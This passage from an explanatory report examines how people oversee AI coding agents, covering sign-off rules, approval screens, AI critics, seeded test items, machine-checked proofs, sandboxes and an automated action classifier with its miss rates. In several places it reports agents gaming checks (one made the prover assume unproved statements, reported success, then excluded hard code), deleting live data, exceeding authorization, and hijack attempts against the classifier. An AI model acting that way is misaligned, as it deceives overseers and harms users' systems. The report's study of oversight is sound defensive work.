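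Defining which changes need a signature is also difficult. A rule that covers only AI-written code would have missed Amazon's wiki incident, in which an engineer acted on AI advice. A broader rule for AI-assisted work depends on people admitting that they used AI, and some won't if it means waiting for approval. AWS's rule avoids this problem because it applies to access to live systems, regardless of who or what wrote the change.

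Open-source projects can't give orders to strangers who send them code, so they make disclosure and responsibility conditions of contributing. Under the Linux kernel's guidance, contributors should name any AI tools they used. AI agents may not add the "Signed-off-by" line, which certifies that the contributor has the right to submit the code. A human must add it, review all the AI-generated code and take full responsibility for the contribution. LLVM, a project that makes tools for building compilers, requires contributors to read AI-generated work before asking anyone else to review it, and to be able to answer questions about it.

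The last requirement, an explanation, is the most useful because a reviewer can test it. Joel Reymont's "Beats me" answer about the OCaml change would have passed a policy that required only disclosure and a declaration of responsibility, but a policy that also required an explanation would have given the maintainers a reason to stop reading there.

*Plausible Is Not Enough* cites research linking the adoption of AI policies to more disclosure and more extensive discussion during review. The policies may have caused this, but projects that already reviewed work carefully may also have been more likely to adopt them. More discussion also doesn't necessarily mean reviewers find more faults. A signature protects against sabotage only if the person signing is honest, and in the xz case a trusted maintainer published the harmful release.

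### Human oversight as permission and as blame

Ben Green (2022), a researcher on technology and public policy, argues in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* that such rules can do more harm than good. Green examined 41 policies on the use of algorithms by governments, for example to assess defendants or benefit claims. Some prohibit fully automated decisions, some require that an official can overrule the algorithm, and some demand that human involvement be "meaningful". Green's argument has two steps:

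1. Research suggests that people are mostly unable to do what these policies expect of them. They defer to bad advice, and when they overrule an algorithm, they often do so wrongly.
2. The promise of human oversight makes it easier for governments to adopt faulty or controversial algorithms, because officials and vendors can point to a person who will supposedly catch the errors.

The second step explains how a check with some value can still increase total harm. Suppose 1% of an agent's commands are dangerous, and a person who approves them stops 13.6% of the dangerous ones, as the testers did in Anthropic's trial. If the company would otherwise have kept the agent away from live systems, adding the approver exposes it to the remaining 86.4%. Even if the company would have run some commands anyway, it might run ten times as many with an approver, and more than eight times as many dangerous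 commands would then get through.

This applies to code and protocols only as far as the evidence supports each step. The first step holds for people who answer long series of permission prompts, but less well for those whose main task is to judge requests. It is weakest where people can check the outcome well, as the scientists did in OpenAI's cloning experiment. The second step is harder to test, because nobody can observe what a company would have done without a human approver. Coding agents may also be so useful that many companies would adopt them even without one.

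Green argues that an agency should have to justify an algorithm publicly and provide evidence that the proposed oversight works before using it, rather than simply leave decisions to it. The public or its representatives should then be able to reject the algorithm. A company following the same approach would measure its approvers' detection rate before relying on them. Very few of the rules above require this.

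The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish is more concerned with what happens to the overseer afterwards. *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019) compares the human operator to a car's crumple zone, the part designed to collapse in a crash to protect the driver. A moral crumple zone protects the reputation of the technology and its makers at the expense of an operator who had only limited control over it. One of its examples is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear power plant. Early accounts concentrated on the operators' mistakes, although a light on the control panel had misled them into thinking an open valve was closed.

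Some recent incidents fit this description better than others. In its statement on Kiro, Amazon attributes the failure to "user error" and emphasises that developers control what the agent may do. An engineer who approved one change might not have known that the access settings also let the agent delete a whole environment. But if that engineer chose the settings, they had real control, and Amazon's explanation is fair. The published accounts don't establish who chose the settings or what the engineer knew.

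Grigorev is not a good example of a moral crumple zone, because he chose the shared set-up, had the skill to read the plan and could have stopped the command. Lemkin had much less control, since Replit gave him no way to enforce his instruction to stop. Some commentators blamed him anyway, but Replit's chief executive accepted that the company should have prevented the deletion.

Blame can also be hard to assign when a person does have a choice. In Forlini's article, Amit Shah, who runs InstaLILY AI, says that someone approving a security fix sees "a recommendation, not the systems it touches". That person may have full authority to reject the fix but too little information to know whether they should.

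### Does responsibility make people refuse?

Defenders of human sign-off can reply that responsibility changes how people behave. Someone who must answer for a change has a reason to read it, and a formal role gives them the authority to reject it, even if a manager is in a hurry. If nobody in particular is responsible, each person can assume somebody else has checked.

*Accountability and Automation Bias* (Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick, 2000) provides some experimental support for this. Students did a simulated flight task with an automated aid that sometimes failed. Those who expected to answer for their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions missed fewer problems that the aid hadn't flagged and followed its wrong advice less often. The wording of the responsibility therefore matters, because an approver who answers for the number of changes they process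 has a different incentive from one who answers for the faults they let through.

In an earlier study of professional pilots by some of the same researchers, however, telling the pilots that they would have to account for their performance did not reliably reduce errors. Pilots who already felt responsible for how they worked with the automation checked it more often and made fewer mistakes. This may mean that companies can't create a sense of responsibility just by assigning it, although more careful pilots may also be more likely to describe themselves as responsible.

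The evidence from software is indirect, because none of it measures whether a named owner catches more faults. In the survey reported in *Plausible Is Not Enough*, some reviewers said they would pause a change that nobody clearly owned. The paper also describes interviews and simulated reviews by Alami and colleagues, which suggest that colleagues who review each other's code come to share responsibility for it, and that using an AI reviewer can weaken that mutual obligation. In Wu and colleagues' survey, people working on safety-critical systems did not report closer review, which is one reason to doubt that naming an owner helps.

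Responsibility can also push people towards approval. Cliff Steinhauer of the National Cybersecurity Alliance, a US non-profit, told Forlini that staff don't always have time to test every security update fully, because attackers can exploit known flaws in the meantime. An engineer may have to answer for a break-in if they spend a week testing a fix, or for an outage if they approve it immediately. Bank of America had 3,000 of its own staff and 1,000 contractors working on flaws exposed by a single AI model, according to a CNBC report that Forlini cites. Making one of them personally responsible for each fix would not help them judge which of the two risks was greater.

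## Tests of better review: changing what the person sees

Sign-off rules require a person to approve a change but don't make the change easier to judge. Researchers have therefore tried to improve the review itself by changing how often people must decide, how much they must read, what evidence they get and what keeps them alert. Most of the experiments are small.

### Asking less often

The simplest way to help tired approvers is to ask them fewer questions. A coding agent can present a plan, get approval once and then run the individual commands without asking again. Reading one page carefully may do more good than clicking through 200 prompts.

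Anthropic reports that Claude Code users reject 39% of plans and only 3% of single prompts, but this doesn't prove that they catch more dangers in plans. Suppose five of 100 plans contain a harmful step, and users reject 39 plans because they would prefer another approach. If their preferences are unrelated to the harm, they will reject about two of the five harmful plans and 37 of the 95 harmless ones. About 5% of the plans they approve will still be harmful, the same as if they had approved everything.

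A plan also leaves out details that can do damage. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) points out that someone who approves a high-level plan can't catch an error in the argument of a low-level command, such as the name of the server to delete. Alexey Grigorev's agent was trying to remove duplicates, which sounds sensible in a plan. The danger was visible only in Terraform's list of what it was about to delete. Approving a plan is a good way to catch misunderstandings of the goal, but commands that can't be undone still need a separate check.

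People can also set rules in advance. In Yan's simulated day of 18 actions, one group of participants chose "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of action: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting something and reading private information. These rules reduced the average number of prompts from 18 to 10.9. But the group blocked only about 40% of the actions that went beyond the user's request, compared with almost 60% in the group that approved every action separately. The rules also did not reliably save time when the time spent writing them was included.

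The main problem was that people often approved overreaches when the assistant asked them. They chose "ask" for 114 of the 140 rules, and they approved 133 of the 148 overreaches that went through. The published numbers imply that people approved at least 58% of the overreaches they were asked about, compared with about 40% in the other group. This is surprising because the rules had removed mostly harmless prompts, which made overreaches more common among the rest. People who had just written rules may have assumed that the rules had already done the filtering, but the two designs differed in too many ways to be sure.

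Asking people to check an agent's work at better moments may help more than asking them less often. In an experiment with 48 people, *When Should Users Check?* (2025) found that confirming the work at intermediate points, instead of only at the end, cut task completion time by 13.54%, and 81% of participants preferred it. An early check can stop an agent from building on a mistake, but these results don't show whether people caught a larger share of mistakes.

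### Smaller changes and ranking by risk

Splitting a large change into smaller ones may improve the detection rate, because reviewers can finish each piece before they get tired. The evidence for this is fairly weak. Cisco's reviewers found fewer defects per thousand lines in larger changes, but nobody assigned the sizes at random, so the larger changes may have differed in other ways. Splitting also leaves the total amount of reading the same. At the 200 to 400 lines recommended in the article on Cisco's reviews, Reymont's OCaml change would become 33 to 65 pull requests, and a reviewer would still have to read them all.

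Removing unnecessary lines saves reading time. Wang and colleagues found that agents' fixes tend to be long, so asking for the shortest adequate change is an easy first step.

Reviewing smaller pieces separately can also hide a fault that depends on several of them. One pull request might add a routine that deletes inactive accounts, and another might change the definition of "inactive" from two years to two weeks. Each could look reasonable to a reviewer who hasn't seen the other. Somebody therefore needs to check what the pieces do together.

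Ranking changes by risk is useful when people can't read everything. Risk depends on the chance of a fault and the damage it would do. A change to a payment routine with a 1% chance of causing a £1 million loss has an expected loss of £10,000. A change to button colours with a 10% chance of causing a £500 loss has an expected loss of £50. A reviewer with time to read only one should read the payment change, although it is less likely to contain a fault.

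*Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) applies the same reasoning to permission prompts. It treats human attention as limited, so each prompt about a routine action leaves less attention for a dangerous one. But someone has to decide which actions are dangerous, and reviewers who labelled 125 agent actions for the paper agreed only moderately about which were risky. Their Fleiss' kappa was 0.52, where 0 means no more agreement than chance and 1 means perfect agreement.

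An organisation can avoid some of these disagreements by deciding in advance how to treat each kind of action. *Securing Computer-Use Agents* (2026) recommends doing this for money transfers, deletions, passwords, permission changes and messages to outsiders. High-impact actions would generally need a preview, confirmation or explicit approval. If reviewers also spent some of their time checking a random sample of the other actions, a saboteur would find it harder to exploit these categories.

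### AI critics

An AI critic reads a change and points out possible faults to the person reviewing it. OpenAI built an early one, CriticGPT, from a GPT-4 model. *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024) describes how it was trained. The researchers paid programmers to insert subtle bugs into code written by ChatGPT and explain each bug. The programmers then rated critiques of the altered code, and the researchers trained CriticGPT to produce critiques that people would rate highly.

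CriticGPT caught substantially more planted bugs than paid human reviewers, who typically had five years' experience with Python and spent about 50 minutes on each example. It also reported many more trivial or imaginary problems. Critiques that made more claims were more likely to include the real bug but also more likely to include false problems, so a critic's detection rate is hard to interpret without knowing how often it raises false alarms.

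Some reviewers started with CriticGPT's comments and edited them. Their reviews were about as thorough as CriticGPT's own and contained fewer imaginary bugs. They often deleted comments but seldom added any, so they mainly helped by removing false alarms. The code samples were short, and both the models and the style of programming are now out of date.

A critic can also help decide which answers people should review. McAleese's team ran CriticGPT on ChatGPT answers that one person had already rated "flawless". When CriticGPT reported a problem, a second person who saw the critique substantially lowered the rating in 24% of cases. Without critiques, second reviewers gave similarly poor ratings to 6% of "flawless" answers. The comparison doesn't separate the benefit of selecting suspicious answers from the benefit of explaining what might be wrong with them.

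Finding a fault prevents harm only if somebody acts on it. *Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review* (Zhong, Noei and colleagues, 2026) analysed 278,790 review conversations from 300 GitHub projects. Developers adopted 16.6% of the specific code changes that AI reviewers suggested and 56.5% of those that people suggested. But the AI reviewers made more than three times as many suggestions, so developers adopted about as many from AI (roughly 14,600) as from people (roughly 14,500).

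Some of the other 83.4% identified real problems. Zhong and colleagues examined 383 unadopted AI suggestions to which somebody had responded. The suggestion was wrong in 28.7% of cases, but in 24.0% the developer made a different fix. In another 11.2%, someone claimed to have fixed the problem, but the researchers found no matching change. Suggestions that nobody answered may have been better or worse than these.

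AI comments look much more successful when judged by how often developers mark them as "resolved", but this means only that somebody closed the discussion, which they can do without changing any code. *Go Home Copilot, You're Drunk* (Cynthia, Widyasari and colleagues, 2026) studied 54,713 comments by three AI reviewers in Python projects. Developers marked 72.9% of comments by GitHub's Copilot as resolved, 67.2% of those by Cursor and 54.8% of those by OpenAI's Codex.

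Unresolved comments can also be useful. Cynthia and colleagues read 470 unresolved discussions in which developers had replied. Developers accepted the AI's comment in 114 of them and rejected it as incorrect in 67. In another 112, they said the code was intentional, often because of project details the AI reviewer didn't have. Only about 7% of all unresolved comments had a reply, so these discussions may not be typical.

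Neither study can give a detection rate, because nobody knows how many faults the code contained. Suppose a critic comments on 80 of 100 faulty changes, but developers fix only 40 of those 80. The critic's detection rate is 80%, but only 40% of the faulty changes get fixed. If the critic also comments on 400 of 1,900 sound changes, five in six of the changes it flags are false alarms. Developers would then have good reason to skim its comments, and might miss more of the real faults.

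### Evidence attached to a change

An agent can attach evidence to its work, such as test results, but people may treat that evidence as proof that the work is correct. *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) asked 36 people with at least basic Python skills to complete six small tasks with a coding agent. In two of the tasks, the agent's code passed the automatic checks but broke a less obvious requirement. The researchers had told participants that these checks covered only basic functionality.

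Participants found and fixed 28 of 71 silent defects (39%). In 34 of the 43 cases where they failed, they rated their confidence that the code met every requirement at four or five out of five. The 39% figure is one of the few direct measurements of how often people catch ordinary mistakes in an agent's code, though each task involved only a single function. Some defects were much harder than others, and the share fixed ranged from 8% to 75% depending on the task.

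Evidence about what an agent did earlier can help people judge its next action. Hossain and colleagues compared four approval screens, each with 20 people:

| What the screen showed | Bad requests stopped | Sound requests stopped | Median time per decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description of the action | 45.0% | 8.3% | 16 seconds |
| The exact details of the action | 56.7% | 10.0% | 23 seconds |
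| The details, the user's restriction and a log of earlier steps | 67.5% | 12.5% | 39 seconds |
| The same facts, organised around the consequence | 75.8% | 14.2% | 33 seconds |

For example, a user might allow an agent to send an auditor only summary totals. The fourth screen would show that the agent had built the attachment from raw invoice rows and was about to send it. The screen would not label this a violation, so the person would still have to compare the action with the restriction.

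Some of the improvement came from greater caution, since people also stopped more sound requests. Under the bell-curve assumption used earlier, people with the short description would have caught about 57% of bad requests if they had stopped 14% of sound ones. The rest of the increase, to 76%, suggests that the extra evidence helped people tell sound requests from bad ones.

Most of that benefit came from adding facts rather than organising them better. After adjustment, people approved 7.9 percentage points fewer bad requests with the fourth screen than with the third, but the plausible range runs from 19.7 points fewer to 3.8 points more. For violations that depended on a chain of several steps, people approved seven of 30 with either screen. The statements in the experiment were always correct, but in a separate test, the monitoring software meant to supply them detected 89.2% of violations.

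Clearer evidence can make people more confident without helping them find more errors. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) asked 12 employees of a large technology company to judge answers an agent had found on the web. Each person judged four answers using an ordinary record of the agent's steps, and four using a new display that listed the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions, with links to the evidence.

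With the new display, overall accuracy rose from 72.9% to 77.1%, or two more correct judgements out of 48. Judging by the published averages, people caught 13 of the 24 wrong answers with each display, and the improvement came entirely from two fewer false alarms. People's average confidence when they accepted a wrong answer rose from 3.6 to 4.8 on a seven-point scale. The new display put a green tick beside a requirement whenever the agent had recorded it as met, so the agent's mistakes could appear as confirmed facts.

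Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues had earlier tested three kinds of summary on 12 people, eight of whom had also taken part in the team's first study. People caught 39% of wrong answers with a flowchart of the agent's steps and 65% with a checklist of requirements. The tasks differed between the summaries, so the comparison is rough. But people who accepted wrong answers often said the agent's process seemed reasonable, and a series of steps can seem reasonable even if one of them is wrong.

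Many people may not read the evidence. In interviews for *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), several software practitioners said they skipped or gave up on the reasoning an agent displayed because it took too much time or attention.

A record of an agent's work can help a reviewer decide what to check. *Diffs Are Cheap, Show Me the Trajectory* (Luo, Gao and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that added a new data conversion method to a Python library. While working, the agent wrote that the method would still follow users' own conversion rules. An AI reviewer with access to this record tested the claim and found that the method ignored one of those rules.

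The researchers gave AI reviewers 339 changes written by agents and counted how many of 882 reference problems they reported. On average, the reviewers reported 23.0% with only the diff and the codebase, 25.9% with the full record as well, and 30.4% when they first turned the record into a list of questions linked to the evidence. Reviewers given the full record read only about 10% of its text.

Some of these gains may come from the original task description, which was in the record of the work but was not given to the reviewers who saw only the diff. An AI model produced the reference problems by comparing each change with a known solution, so some might be differences in approach rather than faults. The percentages also don't include false alarms.

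Luo and colleagues did not test human reviewers. People might benefit from seeing an agent's assumptions, but they would need time to read the record, and a plausible explanation could persuade them to accept faulty code. A saboteur could also write a reassuring explanation. In the study by Shenoy and colleagues, auditors could not reliably detect sabotage even with full records of the work.

### Keeping people alert

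Review software can hide an AI's conclusion until the reviewer has given their own. This is a cognitive forcing function, a design that makes people think about a problem before or while they receive help. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) tested such designs in *To Trust or to Think* and concluded that they can reduce overreliance on AI. Code reviewers might have to list the files they expect a change to affect before they see the agent's summary. An unexpected change to the login code would then stand out.

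Judging first helps only if the reviewer's own judgement is good. In the lung pathology trial, specialists who gave the same wrong answer as the AI had usually been wrong without it too, so keeping their first answers would have prevented few of those errors. Skill also mattered in the experiment by Dissanayake and colleagues, where beginners fixed 17% of the silent defects and advanced programmers fixed 57%, though there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers.

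The same experiment suggests that a visible failure makes people more alert, but only briefly. Participants fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came immediately after a task in which the automatic checks had failed, but only one of 11 when there was a correct task in between. The size of the difference is very uncertain, because those 11 cases came from six people and the paper's overall percentages imply one more success than these counts include.

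Feedback on missed defects may have a longer effect. Participants saw how their first three solutions had performed, then began the next three. They fixed 28% of silent defects in the first round and 51% in the second. Every participant received the feedback, so some of the improvement could have come from practice.

### Test items mixed into real work

Airport security software regularly adds the image of a weapon to the X-ray of an ordinary bag, then tells the baggage screener whether they missed it. A company could similarly mix known dangers into its permission prompts or code reviews to keep people alert and measure how many they catch.

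The test must be harmless even if the person fails it, as it was in Anthropic's trial with paid testers. For code, the system could show the reviewer a faulty version but prevent anyone from merging it. In a laboratory, a supervisor could put a wrong incubation time in a protocol and step in before anyone started work.

Suppose a company mixes 100 dangerous test commands into 10,000 real ones over several months:

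| Test commands | Number | Stopped | Detection rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Obvious dangers | 50 | 44 | 88% |
| Subtle dangers | 50 | 16 | 32% |
| All | 100 | 60 | 60% |

With 100 items, the overall detection rate is plausibly between about 50% and 69%. For the 50 subtle items alone, it is plausibly between about 21% and 46%, so the company can be fairly confident that its approvers miss more than half of the subtle dangers. It could not have learned this from their approval rate.

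The company can also estimate how many real dangers got through. Suppose approvers stopped 500 real commands, and a later investigation found that 20 of them were dangerous. If people catch 60% of real dangers too, there were about 33 in total and 13 got through. If the catch rate is between 50% and 69%, between nine and 20 got through. The other 480 stopped commands were false alarms, a rate of about 4.8%. The company can't measure that rate with the test commands, because all of them are dangerous.

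This estimate is reliable only to the extent that the test items resemble real dangers. McAleese and colleagues found that the bugs people had inserted were more severe on average, and harder to find, than bugs that earlier reviewers had caught in ChatGPT's code. A company will underestimate its approvers if its test items are unusually difficult, and overestimate them if the items are easy to recognise as tests. A clever saboteur may also use a method that nobody thought to include in the tests.

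Keeping people alert would probably take more test items than measuring the detection rate does. In this example, only about 1% of the commands people see are tests, so dangers would still be rare enough for people to stop expecting them. Raising the share of tests to one in ten commands would take about 1,100 tests and give people 11% more prompts to answer. People would probably also stop sound commands more often, as happened in the laboratory searches where bursts of frequent targets improved detection.

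## Tests of other safeguards: checking results and limiting damage

Even with better screens and regular test items, a reviewer has to spot the fault in what they read. Organisations can also test what an instruction does, have a computer check a proof about it, or restrict the damage it can do. These safeguards leave people with less to read, but somebody still has to decide what to test, prove or allow.

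### Checking outcomes

Suppose an AI writes this Python function to find the largest number in a list:

```
def largest(numbers):
    best = 0
    for n in numbers:
        if n > best:
            best = n
    return best
```

The function returns 7 for the list [5, 3, 7] and 9 for the list [2, 9], so it passes both tests. But because it starts from 0, it returns 0 for any list of negative numbers. If a laboratory used it to find the warmest temperature in a freezer that stayed between −80°C and −72°C, it would return 0°C.

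An AI that assumed the numbers would be positive would probably test only positive numbers. A colleague who writes tests from the laboratory's requirements, without seeing the code, is more likely to try a negative reading from a freezer. Asking the AI for more tests is a poor substitute. *What Moves the Ceiling on Automated Audit* (2026) reports that when an AI-generated test is wrong, further AI-generated tests don't reliably expose the error, because they may wrongly reject the same correct code.

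Human-written tests can miss a lot. In *SWE-Proof* (Ma, Mikek and colleagues, 2026), Claude Opus 4.8 tried to fix 500 real software bugs. Of its fixes, 85.0% passed all the hidden tests, but only 58.2% also passed an audit in which an AI looked for inputs where the fix behaved differently from the accepted one. Nearly a third of the fixes that passed the tests failed the audit, although some differences may not matter to users.

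Comparing a program with something that already works can reveal faults nobody thought to test for. A company can run its old and new payroll programs on last month's data and list every difference. Somebody then has to decide which differences are intended, and the comparison won't reveal faults that both programs share or that last month's data didn't trigger. In the GPT-5 cloning experiment, the standard kit served as the baseline.

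The comparison is most useful when the AI had no part in writing the baseline. *The Prover Is the Judge* (Philipp, 2026) describes an agent that wrote software for SSH remote logins and swapped two values in the calculation of the encryption keys. When Philipp tested the software against OpenSSH, an established program, the connection seemed to start normally, but the first encrypted message failed. If the agent had written both ends of the connection with the same mistake, the connection would have worked despite the error.

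A second team can repeat an experiment to check whether the result depended on the first team's reagents or technique. But two teams that follow the same protocol will repeat its mistakes. If a cloning protocol leaves out the antibiotic, for example, both teams may mistake a plate full of the wrong bacteria for success. The second team learns more if it designs its own controls or measures the result differently.

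### Machine-checked proofs

Tests cover only the inputs somebody tried, whereas a proof can cover every possible input. Somebody first writes a specification, a precise statement of what the program must do. The AI then writes the program and a mathematical proof that it meets the specification, and a proof checker, which is ordinary software, confirms each step. *Formal Disco* (2026) argues that a person should read the specification and rely on the checker to verify the program.

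The specification may be only a few lines long, but it is easy to leave something out. For a sorting program, an obvious requirement is that no item in the output is larger than the next:

output[i] ≤ output[i + 1] for every position i except the last

A program that always returns an empty list meets this requirement, because an empty list has no items in the wrong order. Requiring every value from the input to appear in the output rules out that program, but not one that deletes duplicates. The missing requirement is that each value v must appear equally often in both lists:

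count(v, output) = count(v, input) for every v

For the input 3, 1, 3, the three versions of the specification accept different answers:

| Output | Must be in order | Must also contain every input value | Must also contain each value equally often |
|---|---|---|---|
| Empty list | Accepted | Rejected | Rejected |
| 1, 3 | Accepted | Accepted | Rejected |
| 1, 3, 3 | Accepted | Accepted | Accepted |

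If the list contained payments, a program proved correct under either of the weaker specifications could lose some of them. Even the strongest specification doesn't limit how long the program takes or what else it does.

AI systems have become much better at writing programs with proofs. *A benchmark for vericoding* (Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues, 2025) tested AI models on specifications for mostly small programs. The models succeeded on 82% of tasks in Dafny, whose tools find much of the proof automatically, 44% in Verus, and 27% in Lean, where the model has to supply more of the proof. Some of the specifications had trivial solutions, like the empty list above.

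*Vero* (Ye, Lou and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on 43 larger Lean projects, each with several connected parts. The best agent, using GPT-5.5, wrote and proved everything required in 27 of them within 90 minutes. It met 87.3% of the specifications across all projects, but a bug can go undetected if even one is unproved. OpenAI has released several newer models since. *A Rust-to-Lean Verification Pipeline with AI Provers* (Klaus, Tolmach and Conejero, 2026) reports that AI provers have also produced proofs for cryptographic code in real use.

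However, a program can pass verification without any proof that its results are correct. *Verified but Vacuous* (Vempaty, Sompalle and colleagues, 2026) examined programs that Claude Opus 4.7 had written in Dafny using an existing method. On one set of simple tasks, the verifier accepted 99.1% of the programs, but 94.7% of the accepted programs had no formal statement of what their results should be. For those, the verifier confirmed only basic properties, such as that the program would eventually stop. Only 1.9% had a proof linked to a named requirement in a specification.

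Vempaty and colleagues' own system requires that link, yet between 11% and 15% of its verified programs failed hidden tests, depending on the set of tasks. In an example they give, a program is supposed to find the largest number in a list, but the specification requires only that the result be zero or more. A program that returns 0 for the list 5, 3, 7 satisfies it.

Writing a good specification now seems to be harder for AI than meeting one. When Ma and colleagues gave Claude a correct specification, its success rate on the 500 bugs rose from 85.0% to about 95%. Telling Claude only which code to change raised the rate to about 88%, so that information accounts for only part of the gain. Claude's success rate did not improve when it wrote its own specification. AI auditors accepted only 56% of the specifications it wrote from scratch, and rejected the others mostly for leaving out behaviour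 that the bug report required.

A person who reviews a specification therefore has to notice what is missing, which requires knowing what the program is for. This is still much less work than reading all the code. Philipp supervised agents that wrote security software with 49,280 proved statements, and supervising three of the components took about 16 hours in total. The proofs did not cover the swapped SSH values, because nobody had specified their order.

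Agents may also try to get around the checker. When one of Philipp's agents couldn't prove some statements, it told the prover to assume them and reported success. A human reviewer caught this and Philipp prohibited it, but the agent then began excluding difficult code from the proof. Someone therefore has to check which assumptions a proof relies on and which parts of the program it covers.

*Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* describes an attempt to break a compression program that AI agents had written and proved correct. After 105 million automated trials, a Claude agent had found no memory errors in the program itself. But it could crash the part that opens archive files, which nobody had proved correct, and it found a serious memory error in the software that runs all Lean programs.

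The proof checker can be faulty too. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) reports a bug that let Lean accept a short, invalid proof of that theorem. Lean's developers have fixed it, and such bugs are probably much rarer than bugs in ordinary code. A proof about a laboratory protocol would also need a precise model of the chemistry and biology, which usually doesn't exist.

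### Limiting the damage

An agent that can't reach the live database can't delete it, whatever the user approves. A sandbox is the most reliable way to set such a limit. Willison (2026) describes one arrangement in which the agent runs outside the sandbox but every program it starts runs inside. Anthropic considers sandboxes safe but laborious, because someone has to configure each new ability, and tasks that need the internet or the rest of the computer break the isolation. Even inside a sandbox, an agent with access to customer records and the internet could leak the records.

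Narrow permissions are useful when an agent works on a real system. *PegasusAI Studio* (2026) describes a scientific computing service whose agents can freely edit files in the user's project and data folders. By default, the agents must ask before changing the user's other files, because such changes could alter the agents' own permissions. They must also ask before submitting a computing job, even if the user has turned off prompts for routine commands. The person who sets the permissions must know what the agent needs and which files could give it more power than intended.

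Some actions are safe to allow because people can undo them. Version control, which keeps earlier copies of code, lets a programmer reverse a bad edit in seconds. *SoK* (2025), a survey of research on agent permissions, proposes treating an action as riskier the more it changes and the harder it is to undo. A company can make deletion less dangerous by keeping deleted files for 30 days, as long as the agent can't permanently erase them sooner. In the PocketOS incident, a single request erased the backups along with the live data.

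A staged release sends a change to a small share of users first. Bursuc and colleagues mention that the 2024 outage caused by the security company CrowdStrike disrupted 8.5 million devices. If the company had sent the faulty update to 1% of those devices and stopped when they crashed, it would have disrupted about 85,000.

Rare faults are harder to notice in a small group. Suppose a service has a million users and first releases a change to 10,000 of them. A fault that affects one user in 1,000 will harm about ten people in that group, so somebody will probably complain. A fault that affects one in 100,000 has about a 10% chance of appearing in that group, but will harm about ten people after the full release. A saboteur can also delay the harm until everyone has the change, or aim it at one customer who isn't in the first group. A person must decide what to monitor, how long to wait and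 when to stop the release.

None of these measures can recover data, such as a trade secret, that someone outside the company has already copied. As *Same Operation, Different Permission* (2026) points out, a single wrong action by an agent can move money or leak private data before anyone notices. A bank may be able to recover the money. In a lab, a scientist can't recover a sample used up in an experiment, but can try a new protocol on part of it and keep the rest in the freezer. Actions that could injure someone or release something dangerous need to be checked beforehand.

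Developers seem to want these limits. When Wu and colleagues asked what would persuade them to give agents more autonomy, more than half of the responses called for agents that are "bounded, observable, or reversible".

### An automated check on actions

Under the automated check that Anthropic made the default in August 2026, the agent can freely read files and edit the project's own files, because version control lets people inspect and reverse the edits. Most other actions go to a classifier, a separate AI model that allows or blocks each one based on what the action would do and whether the user authorised it.

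The classifier reads the user's messages and the agent's commands, but not the agent's explanations, so the agent can't use them to persuade it to approve an action. A quick first pass lets most actions through, and a slower one reconsiders those that look suspicious. If the classifier blocks an action, the agent looks for a safer approach or asks the user. After three blocks in a row or 20 in a session, the user goes back to approving actions manually.

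In an early test, the classifier wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions, but it missed 17% of 52 real cases in which Claude had gone further than an employee wanted. With so few cases, the true miss rate could plausibly be between 9% and 30%. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier flagged the danger but wrongly classed the action as one the user had agreed to. For example, a request to tidy up a pull request doesn't authorise overwriting its history.

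Anthropic later paid the start-up Apollo Research to attack the check with artificial examples. Anthropic used some of these to strengthen the check, and its miss rate fell from 12% to 7%. In another outside test, none of 720 attempts to hijack three Claude models with planted instructions succeeded while the check was on. But fewer than one in 1,000 such attempts succeeded against Anthropic's latest models without the check, so the result is mostly due to the models' own resistance.

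Anthropic also compared manual approval with the automated check in real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety system had flagged for review. An AI model rated how severe any harm was and how clearly the user had asked for it. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested, such as deleting rows from a live database, occurred in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those with the automated check.

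These are percentages of flagged sessions, so they don't show how often harm occurs across all sessions. Suppose there were 100,000 sessions of each kind. If the safety system flagged 1,000 of the manual ones, 63 would contain serious harm. If it flagged 3,000 of the automated ones, perhaps because blocked commands make a session more likely to be flagged, 72 would. The automated check would then have the lower percentage but more harmful sessions. Anthropic does not report how many sessions it flagged.

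Users also chose how they worked, so the two groups may have differed in skills or tasks. All of them had allowed Anthropic to use their data. "Manual approval" doesn't necessarily mean someone approved the harmful action, because many users had rules that let some commands run without a prompt. The comparison is encouraging and fits the 89% detection rate in the trial with 1,053 testers, but it isn't good evidence that the check more than halves serious harm.

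An outside test shows that the check still needs the user to specify what the agent may do. In *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents*, Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) examined the automated checks in Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex and Alibaba's Qwen Code. The agents got requests such as deleting old files for a range of tickets, without being told whose files they could delete. The three checks approved between 54% and 93% of the actions that exceeded the user's authorization.

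In 132 of the 143 such actions, the agent broke a rule that appeared neither in the request nor in anything it had read. The researchers then added a short statement of the limits, for example that the agent could delete only the user's own files from one project, and had the checks judge the same actions again:

| Product | Excessive actions missed, original request | Excessive actions missed, limits stated | Permitted actions blocked, original request | Permitted actions blocked, limits stated |
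|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 67% | 8% | 42% | 2% |
| Codex | 92% | 20–26% | 10% | 3% |
| Qwen Code | 80% | 20% | 29% | 2% |

When the agents repeated the full tasks with the limits stated, none tried to exceed them in 384 runs. These results are close to a best case because the researchers wrote the statements from the answer key, and the Claude Code figures cover only 24 excessive actions. Even so, a user could prevent more harm by spending a minute stating what the agent may touch than by spending an hour approving prompts.

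### Trusting another AI

One objection to automated checks is that they move trust from one AI to another. Willison is unconvinced by protections that rely on AI because they are "non-deterministic by nature", meaning they may judge the same case differently at different times. Yang and colleagues found such variation when Claude Code's check judged the same 24 actions three times and missed 13, 10 and 16 of them. The agent and the check may also share blind spots, especially if they use the same model, as they did in the Qwen Code test.

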